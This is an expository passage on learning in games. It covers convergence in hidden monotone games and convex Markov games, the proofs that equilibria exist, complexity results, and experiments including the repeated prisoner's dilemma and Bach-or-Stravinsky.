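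When the conditions hold, the convergence rates are similar to those for ordinary monotone games. If the hidden game is strongly monotone, the outputs converge to equilibrium at a geometric rate with exact gradients, and their expected squared distance from equilibrium falls as 1/t with noisy gradients. If the hidden game is only monotone, the guarantee applies to the average of the outputs, and there may be no efficient way to find parameters that produce this average.

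Sakos and colleagues tested the preconditioned method on two games, modified to make them strongly monotone. In matching pennies, both this method and plain gradient descent reached equilibrium, but plain gradient descent was slower and more erratic. In the El Farol bar game, 30 players each chose five numbers that determined their probability of visiting a bar that could become crowded. Over 100 random starts, the preconditioned method converged at a geometric rate, while plain gradient descent did not reach the equilibrium. The players in these experiments chose the inputs to fixed networks, not the weights, so the results do not show that the method works for training large networks.

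### Convex Markov games

In a Markov game, agents act repeatedly, and their actions affect which state comes next. Each agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its occupancy measure records how often each combination of state and action occurs:

μᵢ(s, a) = (1 − γ)·(the sum over t of γᵗ·P(sₜ = s, aᵢₜ = a))

where γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. In an ordinary Markov game, an agent's loss is linear in its occupancy measure when the other policies are fixed. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, allow any continuous loss that is convex in it. An agent can then have goals that do not add up step by step, such as visiting many different states, imitating human behaviour or keeping a dangerous action rare.

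These losses are generally not convex in the policies. Suppose an agent starts in a state, stays with probability p at each step and can never return after leaving. Its occupancy of that state is (1 − γ)/(1 − γp). With γ = 0.9, this is 0.1 when p = 0, 0.18 when p = ½ and 1 when p = 1. If the loss is minus the occupancy, it is linear in the occupancy but concave in p.

The standard existence proof fails because an agent's best responses may not form a convex set of policies. Gemp and colleagues show that the set is still contractible, meaning one can shrink it continuously to a point. Debreu's 1952 theorem needs only this property, so an equilibrium exists in which each agent uses a single policy that may randomise over actions.

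*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a simpler proof that a Nash equilibrium exists, for a broader class of games with differentiable losses. If every state occurs with positive probability under every policy, the most an agent can gain by changing its policy is at most a constant C times the largest gain that its gradient predicts. In the example above, the slope at p = 0 predicts that moving to p = 1 would raise the occupancy by 0.09. The true increase is 0.9, ten times as much, but a zero slope would have meant that no improvement was possible. Every stationary point is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a stationary point exists. The condition on states matters because an agent's gradient contains no information about actions in states that never occur.

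Finding an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard, even for ordinary Markov games. Barakat and colleagues prove that in games with a potential, projected gradient descent reduces the average gain available to any agent from changing only its own policy to ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, treat the two-player zero-sum case as a form of hidden convexity. Sakos and colleagues' method does not apply directly, because each player's occupancy measure also depends on the other player's policy. Kalogiannis and colleagues add a small quadratic penalty on one player's occupancy measure, which gives that player a unique best response that changes gradually with the other player's policy. Gradient methods in which the players take turns then reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

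For general convex Markov games, Gemp and colleagues minimise an upper bound on exploitability, the most any agent could gain by changing its policy. Their algorithm has no convergence guarantee and requires a model of how actions affect future states. It usually starts with a bonus for varied behaviour, which is gradually removed.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this bonus encourages agents to try mutual cooperation. The algorithm found a policy that cooperates with probability 0.73 after mutual cooperation and defects with probability 0.81 after mutual defection. Each agent earned 0.47 per round. The alternating-gradient baseline and a standard solver both found constant defection, which earned 0.33. When the algorithm started with a penalty for departing from human behaviour instead, it found a policy close to that of people in an earlier experiment. This policy earned 0.48, compared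 with 0.46 for the human policy, and its exploitability was 0.00014, compared with 0.47.

Other experiments kept the additional goal throughout. In a simulated warehouse, two robots could collect packages quickly or slowly, and moving fast was dangerous when both were at the collection point. Penalizing them for moving fast there too often lowered the probability that they did so from 69% to 42%.

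In another game, two players wanted to attend a concert together, but one preferred Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they met at a concert, the player who preferred it earned 3 and the other earned 2. If they did not meet, both earned nothing. Gemp and colleagues penalised any difference between how often the players met at each concert. In all ten trials, each player chose its favourite 60% of the time, whatever had happened before. They met equally often at both concerts but missed each other 52% of the time, so each earned an average of 1.2. Each would have earned 2 if they had always met at the concert it liked less.
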